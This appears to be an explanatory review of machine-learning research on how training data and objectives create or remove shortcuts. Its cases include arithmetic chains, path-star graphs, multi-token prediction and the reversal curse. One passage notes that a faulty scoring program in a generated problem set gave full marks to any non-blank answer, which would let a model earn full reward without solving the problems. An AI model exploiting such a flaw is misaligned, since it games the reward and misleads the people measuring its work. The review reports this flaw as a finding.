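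Detecting a mistake was much easier than fixing it. A very small amount of fine-tuning gave the error-free model a 99% accurate mistake detector. But when the researchers used the detector to make the model go back and retry, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to about 80%.

Real solutions rarely contain suitable mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones, made by copying the start of a later step into an earlier position. Average accuracy reached 95.5% with a 10% chance of a fake mistake, but fell to 74.6% with a 50% chance. Copying a later step requires no understanding of the problem, but it sometimes marks a good step as wrong, which may explain why accuracy fell at the higher rate.

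These are gains in ability on problems longer than any in training. The study does not identify a wrong rule that the error-free model was following, so it is unclear whether the gains came from avoiding a shortcut.

The failure of light fine-tuning may also be specific to this setting. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) reports that adding correction data to fine-tuning improved all five pretrained language models on all five tasks, and that stronger models improved more. Those models were pretrained on a broad range of text, while the models in the synthetic experiment were pretrained only on error-free solutions to one family of problems.

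### When shuffling produces a shortcut

Shuffling helped with biographies but hurt in arithmetic. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on short chains of equations. For example, given a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b, the model had to find c. It had to answer immediately, so any intermediate steps had to take place in its internal activations, which is called latent reasoning. Training problems had one to five steps, and the researchers removed test problems whose earlier calculations had appeared in training.

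When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model scored 100% on problems of up to five steps. It also scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, though it had seen neither length in training. To see how it solved them, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a slightly different problem and measured the effect on the answer. The model appeared to calculate each intermediate value and pass it on to the next step. If two problems had different numbers but the same value for b, swapping activations after the model had calculated b had little effect on the answer.

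The researchers then trained a model on the same problems with the equations in random order. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%. On five-step problems in the standard order, it scored 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

Lin and colleagues conclude that this model combined the numbers without working out the variables. This works in the example above, where 6+2−3+4 gives the right answer, 9, but it fails if the middle equation is b=3−a. The explanation also fits the finding that the order of the equations at test time hardly mattered, since a sum is the same in any order.

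Surprisingly, the arithmetic model did not learn the intended rule even though counterexamples to its shortcut were common in the training data. After the first step, a quarter of the steps subtracted a variable, so about 68% of the five-step training problems (1 − 0.75⁴) contained at least one such step. Chaining the numbers failed on most of these. In MNLI, by contrast, counterexamples to the overlap rule were rare. The result was the same with more data and with other models.

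The result probably differs from the biography result because the remaining rule is harder to learn. Shuffling the biographies made the earlier facts unreliable, but a model could still learn to link each fact to a name. With shuffled equations, the model must find where each variable is defined and put the calculations in order before it writes anything. Vompa and Tammet's balanced logic puzzles had a similar problem, and their model improved when it learned to write out proofs. Varying the data can make a shortcut unreliable, but the model also needs a workable way to learn the rule that replaces it.

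Even the successful model had an easier task than its score suggests, because in the standard order the variable in each equation is always the result of the previous equation, so a model never has to read variable names. Its high accuracy on longer problems shows that it learned to reuse intermediate results, but it may have relied on the fixed order to find them.

### How much exposure reinforcement fine-tuning needs

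Reinforcement fine-tuning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how much a model needs to have seen before this stage. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

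The pretraining data included problems of 2 to 20 operations from one setting. Any problems from the second setting had only two operations, and the researchers varied their share of the data. They then fine-tuned all the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each setting. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second setting when it had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it had made up 1%, they could solve even its 20-operation problems in at least one of 128 attempts.

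These scores are more informative about shortcuts than most, because a program checked every step of each solution against the correct calculation, and a right answer reached by wrong steps did not count. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding both correct steps and correct answers. This reduced structural errors in the solutions and raised first-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5% on problems harder than those in training. The method requires a program that can check each step, which is not available for most language tasks.

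However, models could still learn to solve harder problems than those they saw in pretraining. In another experiment, models that had seen problems of up to 10 operations in pretraining improved on problems of 15 to 20 after reinforcement fine-tuning on problems of 11 to 14. The fine-tuning problems had to be difficult but still solvable for the models.

### From invented worlds to web text

These experiments are strong because the researchers know exactly what the models were trained on. If two models differ only in whether their training biographies were shuffled, the shuffling explains the difference in their answers. One clear failure is also enough to disprove a general claim, such as that a model which has memorised a fact can always learn to answer questions about it.

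The quantities are much less likely to carry over to web text. Five rewordings and 1% exposure were enough in datasets with a few templates and one kind of problem, but web text is far more varied and covers facts far less evenly. Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings and orders, so retrieval should fail mostly for facts that appear rarely or always in the same form. The celebrity experiment suggests that variety in how other facts are written may help the model retrieve even some of these.

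Some evidence suggests that the failures themselves also occur in larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results with 20 million invented people and a model of a billion parameters, and they cite later work that confirmed their findings in Llama-7B, an ordinarily pretrained model. Lin and colleagues tested four large models released in 2024 on three-step arithmetic, telling them to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of equations that subtracted a variable rose from zero to two. The researchers could not inspect its activations, so the evidence that it used the same shortcut is only behavioural. The result doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning.

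Negative results about fine-tuning are harder to generalise. A model pretrained only on biographies starts fine-tuning with far fewer abilities than one pretrained on web text, and the broader model may already have learned something close to the missing skill. Testing properly whether the results hold for broader models requires pretraining large models more than once, which is expensive.

### Adding reasoning data early or late

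In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) varied the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained four versions from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, code and mathematics. For the other three, 20% of the data was questions with worked answers, from a different source in each. One source was a small, carefully chosen set of 1.2 million examples with long reasoning, and another was a broad collection of 336 billion tokens with uneven quality. All four versions then went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

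| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 26.6 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | – | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so scores cannot be compared across columns. The version that had seen both sets kept its advantage after reinforcement fine-tuning, averaging 56.7 against 37.9 for the version with no reasoning data in pretraining. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, it scored 45.2% and the other version scored 12.3%.

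Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for data missing from pretraining. They have strong evidence that including the data in pretraining gives a large and lasting advantage, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning cannot make up for leaving it out. When the model pretrained without the data received twice as much fine-tuning data, it closed most of the gap with the model pretrained on the small set. It scored slightly higher in science (40.7 against 40.0) and remained far behind only in code (14.6 against 24.8).

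The total amount of reasoning data was probably unequal too. Pretraining used 200 billion tokens of it, a fifth of the trillion-token total. Even if doubled, the 4.8 million fine-tuning examples would have to average over 20,000 tokens each to match that. A fairer test would move the same tokens from pretraining to fine-tuning.

Doubling a varied, mixed-quality fine-tuning set barely changed the average score and lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5. Data quality mattered more than breadth in fine-tuning, while the reverse was true in pretraining.

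These scores can't distinguish a model that learned the intended rule from one that learned a shortcut. Much of the added data and several of the benchmarks consisted of mathematics questions, so the extra training could have improved general reasoning, familiarity with common question types, or both.

### Warming up on abstract data

A proposal that takes less compute is to begin with meaningless text. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) first trains models on the output of simple programs, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists or lists with the repeats removed, and then continues with ordinary pretraining. Han and colleagues' account of how pretraining leads to shortcuts partly motivated this approach. Strings of brackets contain no associations between meaningful words for a model to exploit.

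In one experiment, a two-layer model had to find the value paired with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. Its accuracy was about 10% without a warm-up and 98% after a warm-up on balanced brackets. Shuffling the symbols within each warm-up sequence removed the benefits, so the benefits depended on the structure of the sequences. The retrieval test was in-distribution, so it does not show which rule the model learned.

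The warm-up also helped larger models, with gains continuing up to 1.3 billion parameters. About two million warm-up tokens, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, were enough to improve on ordinary pretraining. Warmed-up models matched the loss of ordinary ones with 55% of the data for web text, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues offer good evidence that the warm-up makes training more efficient. The claim that it prevents shortcuts remains a hypothesis, because a lower loss could come from better reasoning or from learning more correlations.

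The efficiency gains may also be less dependable than they look. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested bracket warm-ups in six European languages with models of 253 to 884 million parameters, training each model three times from different random starting points. For the smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of language, bracket type and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The warm-up helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for six, and gave mixed results for the other 22. English was the exception, with consistent gains in seven of eight combinations. The larger experiments by Jiang and colleagues mainly used operations on lists, so this study was not a direct repeat of their work.

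Timing also seems to matter. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, rebuilt most of the warm-up data and mixed it into the later training of a 3-billion-parameter model, as 20% of the tokens. The model scored 31.3 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, compared with 33.1 without the added data. It did slightly better on one of the other three reasoning tests and slightly worse on two. The paper's own collection, which covers 50 kinds of problem including logic, planning and code, raised the DROP score to 41.7. This comparison provides little evidence about using abstract data as a first stage, but it suggests that such data is not useful at every stage.

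Sileo and colleagues also found that training on written steps can be less useful than training on short answers. For parsing sentences and finding paths through graphs, they trained models either on short answers or on a complete and correct record of how an algorithm finds them. The models trained on short answers did better on other tasks, even when the training budgets were equal. In the logic puzzles, writing out proofs had helped models solve the puzzles themselves. Copying every operation of an algorithm may teach a model less that it can use on other tasks.

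Generated data can introduce new shortcuts. Sileo and colleagues checked Reasoning Gym, a widely used collection of generated problems, and confirmed serious faults in 13 of its 105 tasks. One of its scoring programs gave full marks to any non-blank answer, so a model trained on that reward could earn full marks without solving the problem.

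## Path-finding experiments that change the training objective

Teacher forcing is another suspected source of shortcuts, and changing the training text does not remove it. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their argument against teacher forcing with a puzzle that a person can solve in seconds. Other researchers have since trained models to solve some versions of the puzzle by changing the objective, and other versions by changing only the training examples, so they disagree about what the original models' failure implies.

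### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node and several arms that lead away from it. The arms never branch or meet, and each node is labelled with a number. A model receives all the edges in random order, followed by the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. It has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

For example, a graph might have the arms 7→3→9→4 and 7→12→5→8. The model might receive the edges 9→4, 7→12, 3→9, 5→8, 7→3 and 12→5, with 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 12, 5, 8. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards, since the only edge into 8 comes from 5, and the only edge into 5 comes from 12, which is next to the start. The only decision is whether to begin with 3 or 12, because each later node has at most one outgoing edge.

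Teacher forcing lets the model avoid working backwards for most of the answer. When it predicts the node after 12, it has already been given the correct path up to 12, so it can find the edge that begins with 12 and copy the other end. It can do the same for the node after 5. This rule, called the Clever Hans cheat, is always right in training even though it doesn't use the goal.

The rule doesn't determine the first step, because 7→3 and 7→12 both begin with 7. A model that has learned nothing else picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. If there are d arms, it reaches the goal with probability 1/d.

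The formula for the loss shows why this is hard to correct. If p is the prompt and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the nodes after the start, the teacher-forced loss is:

−[log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + log P(r₃ | p, r₁, r₂)]

Once the model can follow edges, it gives r₂ and r₃ a probability close to 1, and their loss terms fall almost to zero. The r₁ term stays at log 2, about 0.69, if the model guesses between two arms. From then on, only the r₁ term can train the model to work backwards.

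Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a single node is too little to learn from. Suppose the solution takes five steps, and each step could be any of ten simple operations, such as finding a node in the edge list and reading the token k places before it, for ten values of k. That makes 100,000 (10⁵) possible programs. A program with one wrong step ends up at an unrelated node, so the model gets no sign that it is getting closer, even when the other four steps are correct. With C candidate operations and l steps, search time grows at least as fast as Cˡ. With ten operations, a 20-step solution would mean searching 10²⁰ programs.

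This bound depends on strong assumptions, as the paper acknowledges. A model that tends to repeat the same operation at every step would have only ten programs to try. Some networks could also solve the puzzle with parallel operations instead of a long sequence.

### Three ways of training on the same graphs

The researchers trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape, using labels from 0 to 99. They tried a small transformer and a Mamba model (a different kind of network), both trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, which was already pretrained on web text. With ordinary training, all three did about as well as guessing. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

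| Arms | Nodes in the path | Guessing | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In-distribution testing reveals this shortcut, unlike the overlap rule in MNLI. The training and test graphs come from the same source, but during testing the model has to generate the earlier nodes itself.

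To check that the models had learned the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first node, often on the wrong arm. GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end at least 99.7% of the time on every kind of graph except the one with 20 arms, where the models had trouble fitting even the training data.

The small transformer made its mistake at the first step. When given the correct first node, it almost always completed the path, even when the path was 40 nodes long. The failure therefore can't be explained by small errors accumulating, which is a more familiar criticism of next-token prediction. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a model would make at least one mistake in 87% of 200-token answers.

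They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. It still did no better than guessing, with 50.2% accuracy on the simplest graphs. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the cheat is harmful because it stops the model from using the other nodes to help learn it.

Teacherless training is meant to restore that help. It replaces the revealed part of the answer with a placeholder, written here as □, that carries no information:

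−[log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, □) + log P(r₃ | p, □, □)]

In the example, the model now has to predict 12, 5 and 8 from the prompt alone. It can copy 8, because the prompt gives the goal. It can find 5 by going one edge back from 8, and 12 by going one edge back from 5, so it can learn the solution one step at a time. GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes first, as this explanation predicts.

The method's best scores did not hold across all graphs and models. On the graphs with 20 arms or 20-node paths, GPT-2 Large could not fit even the training data. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graphs, and Mamba succeeded on none. As with the balanced logic puzzles, some models could not learn the task once the shortcut was removed.

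Writing the path backwards worked much better, but it changes the data and keeps the objective. If the answer is 8, 5, 12, 7, the model can find every node by looking up one edge, and teacher forcing does no harm. Even the models trained from scratch scored above 96% on every graph except the one with 20 arms. The models could therefore learn the necessary steps, but reversing the path only worked because the researchers knew which order made the problem easy.

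### Whether next-token prediction can learn the task

The failure is easy to reproduce, but its cause is disputed. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports chance-level accuracy on path-star graphs of several sizes, and the same difficulty with the first node alone.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small transformers from scratch on 100 million examples, generating new graphs throughout so that the models could not memorise a fixed set. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes, but several small changes to the training examples made the task learnable while keeping next-token prediction.

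One change was to make the target in training a random node on the correct arm, instead of always the last one, while keeping the same answer. In the example above, the target might be 12, 5 or 8. If it is 12, the model can copy it as the first node. If it is 5, the model has to go back one edge, and if it is 8, two. The model learns steps from the easier prompts that it needs for the harder ones. In testing, the target was always the last node.

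The cheat was still available in this version, since the model could copy every node after the first by following an edge. Frydenlund therefore concludes that a model can learn the task without anyone blocking the cheat, as long as training includes simpler versions of the problem. Training on arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs. Hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes, a milder form of teacherless training, worked too.

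The order of the edges also mattered. A transformer that predicts the next token can pass information only forwards through the text, so it needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first in the list. Transformers could learn the task on some graphs when the edges of each arm always appeared in order, even with edges from other arms in between.

Frydenlund calls the original claim about next-token prediction "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". The experiments refute the strong version of the claim, that the objective makes this kind of problem unlearnable. They also make the original setup look unusual, because all its training graphs were the same size, whereas ordinary text probably contains easy and hard versions of many problems.

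However, the tests used at most five arms and 15 nodes per path, and every method stopped working as the graphs grew. When Frydenlund went back to a fixed training set, labels up to 100 and the original prompt order, naming random targets succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. An earlier study had found that the same change did not work.

Letting the model write intermediate notes did not solve the problem either. In one version, the model first listed the nodes of the correct arm in any order. Listing them backwards from the goal would have made the task trivial, but the models did not learn to do this. In another version, the models had to match the first node of each arm with its last, and they learned the main task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could identify the first nodes and the last nodes but could not match them. Frydenlund takes this as evidence that the hard part is reconstructing an arm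 from scattered edges, not planning.

### Inserting the future into the text

If the model struggles because the hardest decision comes first, a developer can put an easier step before it. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later part of each answer and inserted it before the decision, between two special markers. In the example, the training text might become 7, [5], 12, 5, 8. Finding 5 takes one step back from the goal, and finding 12 then takes one step back from 5.

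The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on 200,000 graphs, and half of the training examples contained insertions. The inserted part varied in length and never included the first node or the goal. The objective was still next-token prediction, except that the model was not trained to predict the opening marker. During testing, the model could either answer directly or first write its own subgoal between the markers.

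| Arms and nodes in the path | 1B, ordinary | 1B, insertions, direct answer | 1B, insertions, own subgoal | 3B, ordinary | 3B, insertions, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 2 arms, 10 nodes | 50% | 50% | 91% | 50% | 100% |

The direct answers are the most informative because the model had no extra tokens to work with, so the insertions had changed what it could do internally. On the longer path, the 1-billion-parameter model needed to write a subgoal before answering, while the 3-billion-parameter model did not.

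The table also contains evidence for Frydenlund's side of the dispute, since the larger Llama model solved the two easiest kinds of graph with ordinary training. Bachmann and Nagarajan had noted that this could happen if a model had learned useful steps in pretraining. But the same model did no better than guessing on the other two kinds, so neither its size nor its pretraining removed the problem.

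The method also helped on the harder task of writing out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% with direct generation and to 51% when the model wrote its own subgoal. Inserting a random later step worked better on these graphs than choosing the step by a rule. This is encouraging because developers working with ordinary text would rarely know which future passage is useful.

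### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is the best-known change to the objective. The model still sees the correct earlier text, but at each position it predicts the next k tokens instead of one. For the text x₁ to xₜ, the loss is the average of −log P(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ) for m from 1 to k. After training, the developer can drop the extra predictions and have the model write one token at a time. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, trace the approach to ProphetNet, a 2020 system, and to 2024 work that extended it to large language models.

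At the start node in the example, a model trained with k = 3 has to predict 12, 5 and 8 together. This gives it the same series of steps as teacherless training. The model can still copy the next node along an edge later in the path, so this objective only weakens the cheat.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared multi-token prediction with next-token prediction in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two arms and five nodes in each path. Predicting one extra token gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while next-token prediction stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of training data.

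Huang and colleagues then designed a task to test whether avoiding the cheat fully explained multi-token prediction's advantage. In their binary tree, every node before the last level has two outgoing edges, so seeing the correct previous node still leaves two choices for the next. Next-token prediction began to learn this task and improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. The result is consistent with Frydenlund's finding that the cheat is not the only obstacle, although they see it as a reason to change the objective.

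The advantage extended to two other puzzles. In Countdown, the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token prediction to 64.9% when the model predicted seven tokens. In 3-SAT, the model sets each of several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven. A wrong early choice in 3-SAT can make a solution impossible, so looking ahead plausibly helps more there than in Countdown.

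Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for a simplified two-layer model and a graph with one node between the start and the goal. In their solution, the first layer attends to the goal, and the second finds the goal in the edge list and retrieves the node before it. The model can represent this solution under either objective, but training reaches it under only one.

At the beginning of training, the second layer spreads its attention evenly over the whole prompt. Under next-token prediction, the first layer gets its training signal only through this untrained second layer. The loss therefore trains the first layer to attend more to the edge list, which contains the correct node, and less to the goal. Multi-token prediction adds an output that reads directly from the first layer and is trained to predict the goal, so the first layer learns to attend to the goal. The second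 layer then only has to learn a simple matching task.

This proof holds parts of the network fixed and covers a very short path. Bachmann and Nagarajan list paths of that length among the cases that ordinary training should learn easily. The proof therefore shows one way next-token prediction can fail, but it may not explain why full-size models fail. In its favour, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction on five-armed graphs.

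The usual method of multi-token prediction adds a separate output layer for each extra token it predicts, which is awkward when fine-tuning a model pretrained without these layers. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) instead insert extra tokens, called registers, between the ordinary ones. Each register predicts a token a randomly chosen number of places ahead. The ordinary tokens cannot attend to the registers, so developers can remove the registers after training without changing how the model works. The total loss is a weighted sum, (1−a) times the next-token loss plus a times the register loss.

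GPT-2 Large solved path-star graphs of several sizes when fine-tuned this way. The gains were much smaller on mathematics problems with written reasoning. With the standard GSM8K training set, Gemma 2B rose from 38.9% to 42.1% and Llama 3 8B from 66.4% to 67.9%. With a much larger training set, Llama gained only 0.3 points. Gerontopoulos and colleagues also trained the ordinary models for longer, which didn't help, and so ruled out extra computation as the explanation. But the mathematics tests don't show whether the gains came from avoiding a shortcut.

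Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting the exact token several places ahead is too difficult to be a useful extra objective. They relax the task by having the model rank tokens by how soon each will appear. In the path example, it would have to rank 12 above 5, and 5 above 8. The ranking objective solved path-star graphs on which both next-token and ordinary multi-token prediction failed, so the success Huang and colleagues report does not extend to every graph. Frydenlund had also found that ranking future nodes worked better than treating them as an unordered set. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) approaches the same puzzle with diffusion models, which fill in text over several rounds instead of from left to right.

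### From path-finding to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan expect similar failures in any text where the writer must plan a later part before writing an earlier one. In their example, a friend betrays the hero of a story and later turns out to have been a double agent. The writer planned the revelation before writing the betrayal. During training, however, the model predicts the revelation with the betrayal already in its context, so it can learn to write a revelation that fits without learning to plan one. They predict that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them.

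They present this as a conjecture and say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation. It would probably be less severe there. A path-star graph has only one correct first node, and its random labels give no clue to which one it is, whereas a story has many acceptable continuations and its opening often contains clues about what comes next. A model can also write a plan before the story, although Frydenlund's experiments with intermediate notes suggest that it may need training on useful plans.

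Addition is a somewhat more realistic case, because the first digit of a sum can depend on carrying from the later ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training. Writing the digits of the answer in reverse was slightly more efficient still. The researchers could not identify exactly what shortcut the ordinarily trained model was using.

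Thankaraj and colleagues come closest to testing the conjecture about stories. They fine-tuned a model on 300,000 short children's stories, some of which had a sentence from later in the story inserted as a goal. GPT-4 then compared the model's stories with those of an ordinary model prompted with examples. It preferred the fine-tuned model's stories 76.5% of the time when a goal was specified, but only 40% of the time when both models wrote freely. The insertions made the model easier to steer, but there is no sign that they improved its own planning.

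Training a model to predict tokens further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which proposes training a model to predict its own next internal state, found this consistently when it compared several objectives on stories.

The best evidence about general pretraining comes from Zuhri and colleagues, who trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on as many as 104 billion tokens of educational web text. At 7 billion parameters, multi-token prediction scored below next-token prediction on seven of nine standard benchmarks, while predicting the order of tokens scored above it on seven. They also trained the models further on mathematics before the last two tests in this table:

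| Test of the 7B model | Next token | Four tokens | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 55.9 | 53.1 | 57.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.5 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 67.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 24.3 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.5 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.7 | 19.3 | 20.4 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multi-token prediction. To keep the number of parameters similar during training, the researchers removed three layers from the shared part of the network to make room for the extra outputs. This left the model with fewer layers once those outputs were discarded. Their version of DeepSeek's variant of multi-token prediction scored only 7.5% on GSM8K, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of training.

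They also summarise a more favourable result from the main 2024 study of multi-token prediction, by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues. It found gains in coding, but only for models above roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and smaller models got worse. Predicting four tokens at once worked better for coding than predicting eight. Like the benchmarks in the table, these tests measure overall ability, not reliance on a shortcut.

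Developers have adopted the method anyway. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the released models trained with it. One reason is that a model that keeps its extra outputs can generate text faster by drafting several tokens and then checking them. This works whether or not the model has learned to plan.

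## Data and objective remedies compared on reversed facts

The results of the experiments on biographies and path-finding are hard to compare because the experiments used different remedies on different tasks. However, researchers have tried both data and objective remedies on one failure, the reversal curse. A language model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

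Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a film, with 30 wordings of each fact. They gave the model a description and asked for the name. The model was right 96.7% of the time when the training statements had put the description first. When the statements had put the name first, it was never right, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

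Larger models were no better at reversing facts, and neither were models trained on more facts or on other facts stated in both orders. Varying the wording, which had helped models retrieve facts from biographies, also made no difference. The models have the necessary logic, since they easily reverse a statement in the prompt, but they fail when the fact is stored only in their parameters.

Reversed facts allow a fairly clean comparison because the training text contains every answer, guessing scores close to zero, and researchers can test any remedy on the same questions. It is less clear whether the failure is a shortcut. The rule "this description follows this name" is right on every training sentence and fails when the order changes, which fits the definition. But a model that relies on word overlap has a cue that leads it to a wrong answer, whereas here the model seems to have no link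 from the description to the name.

### Word order as the cause

A model might fail on a reversed fact because it does not know that "child" is the inverse of "parent", or only because the names come in a different order. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, tested these two explanations on 1,513 pairs of real celebrities and their parents. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on sentences of the form "A is B's child". The model answered "Who is A's father?" or "Who is A's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, although the relation word was new. It scored only 1.4% on "Who is B's child?", which keeps the relation word but reverses the names. Adding worked examples of the reasoning to the prompt did not raise that score.

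Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace this to the training objective. The probability of a pair of names can be written in two ways:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Next-token prediction on text where A comes before B trains a model to estimate P(A) and P(B | A). These determine P(A | B) through Bayes' rule, but nothing in training makes the network compute it.

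### Reversed and permuted text

The simplest data remedy is to add text that states the facts in the missing order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on their invented biographies, then gave them facts about a person and asked for the name. Even with all six facts, the models could almost never produce even a first name. Training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person did not help, and neither did including questions from the start of training. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some of the facts before the name.

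Few authors write biographies that way, so Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, produced the reversed text automatically. They trained models on each passage twice, once in its normal order and once reversed. Accuracy depended on the size of the reversed units. Reversing the order of single words turns "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to", which trains the model to produce the name in an order it will never need. On pairs of invented code names, this method gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but 2% for five-word names. Keeping each name intact gave 100% for both. Reversing the order of random segments also worked if the segments could be as long as the names.

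In pretraining, the gains were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models either on two trillion tokens in normal order or on one trillion in both orders. When asked for the celebrity child of a given parent, the ordinary model gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for 3.9% of questions, compared with 10.4% for the best reverse-trained model. Across nine standard benchmarks, the reverse-trained version that used random segments scored only slightly lower than the ordinary model, averaging 48.8 against 49.4, although the ordinary model was trained on twice as much text.

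Guo and colleagues used another language model to split sentences into phrases, then trained a model on the phrases in original, reversed or shuffled order. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose from 1.4% to 94.3%. On a set of questions and answers, accuracy in the untrained direction rose from 3% to 87%, while accuracy in the trained direction fell from 100% to 90%.

Training on reversed text can also teach a new shortcut. A model that sees both orders may treat every relation as symmetric, and wrongly infer from "Alice likes Bob" that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with one-way chains from A to B to C, asking what came before or after B. When they reversed the order of the names without marking the text as reversed, the model was about 54% accurate and wrongly treated the relation as symmetric in 44% of cases. Adding markers around the reversed text raised accuracy to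 100%.

### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to avoid reversed text altogether. They paired 100 husbands and wives at random and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of question for each couple:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" (Bob), repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" (Alice)
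- "The name of Bob is?" (Bob)

Only the first kind contains information about who married whom. The test question was "The wife of Bob is?", and no training example led from Bob to Alice. The model may treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike because both lead to the name Bob, and so apply what it has learned about the wife of one to the other. Accuracy rose from about zero to about 50%.

The paper also proves that a one-layer model can learn to reverse facts from data of this kind, but the proof represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it assumes that the model already knows the two relations are inverses. In practice, the wording mattered a great deal. According to the theory, replacing the second question with "The name of Alice is?" (Alice) should work, but the Llama model trained with that question never learned to reverse any facts.

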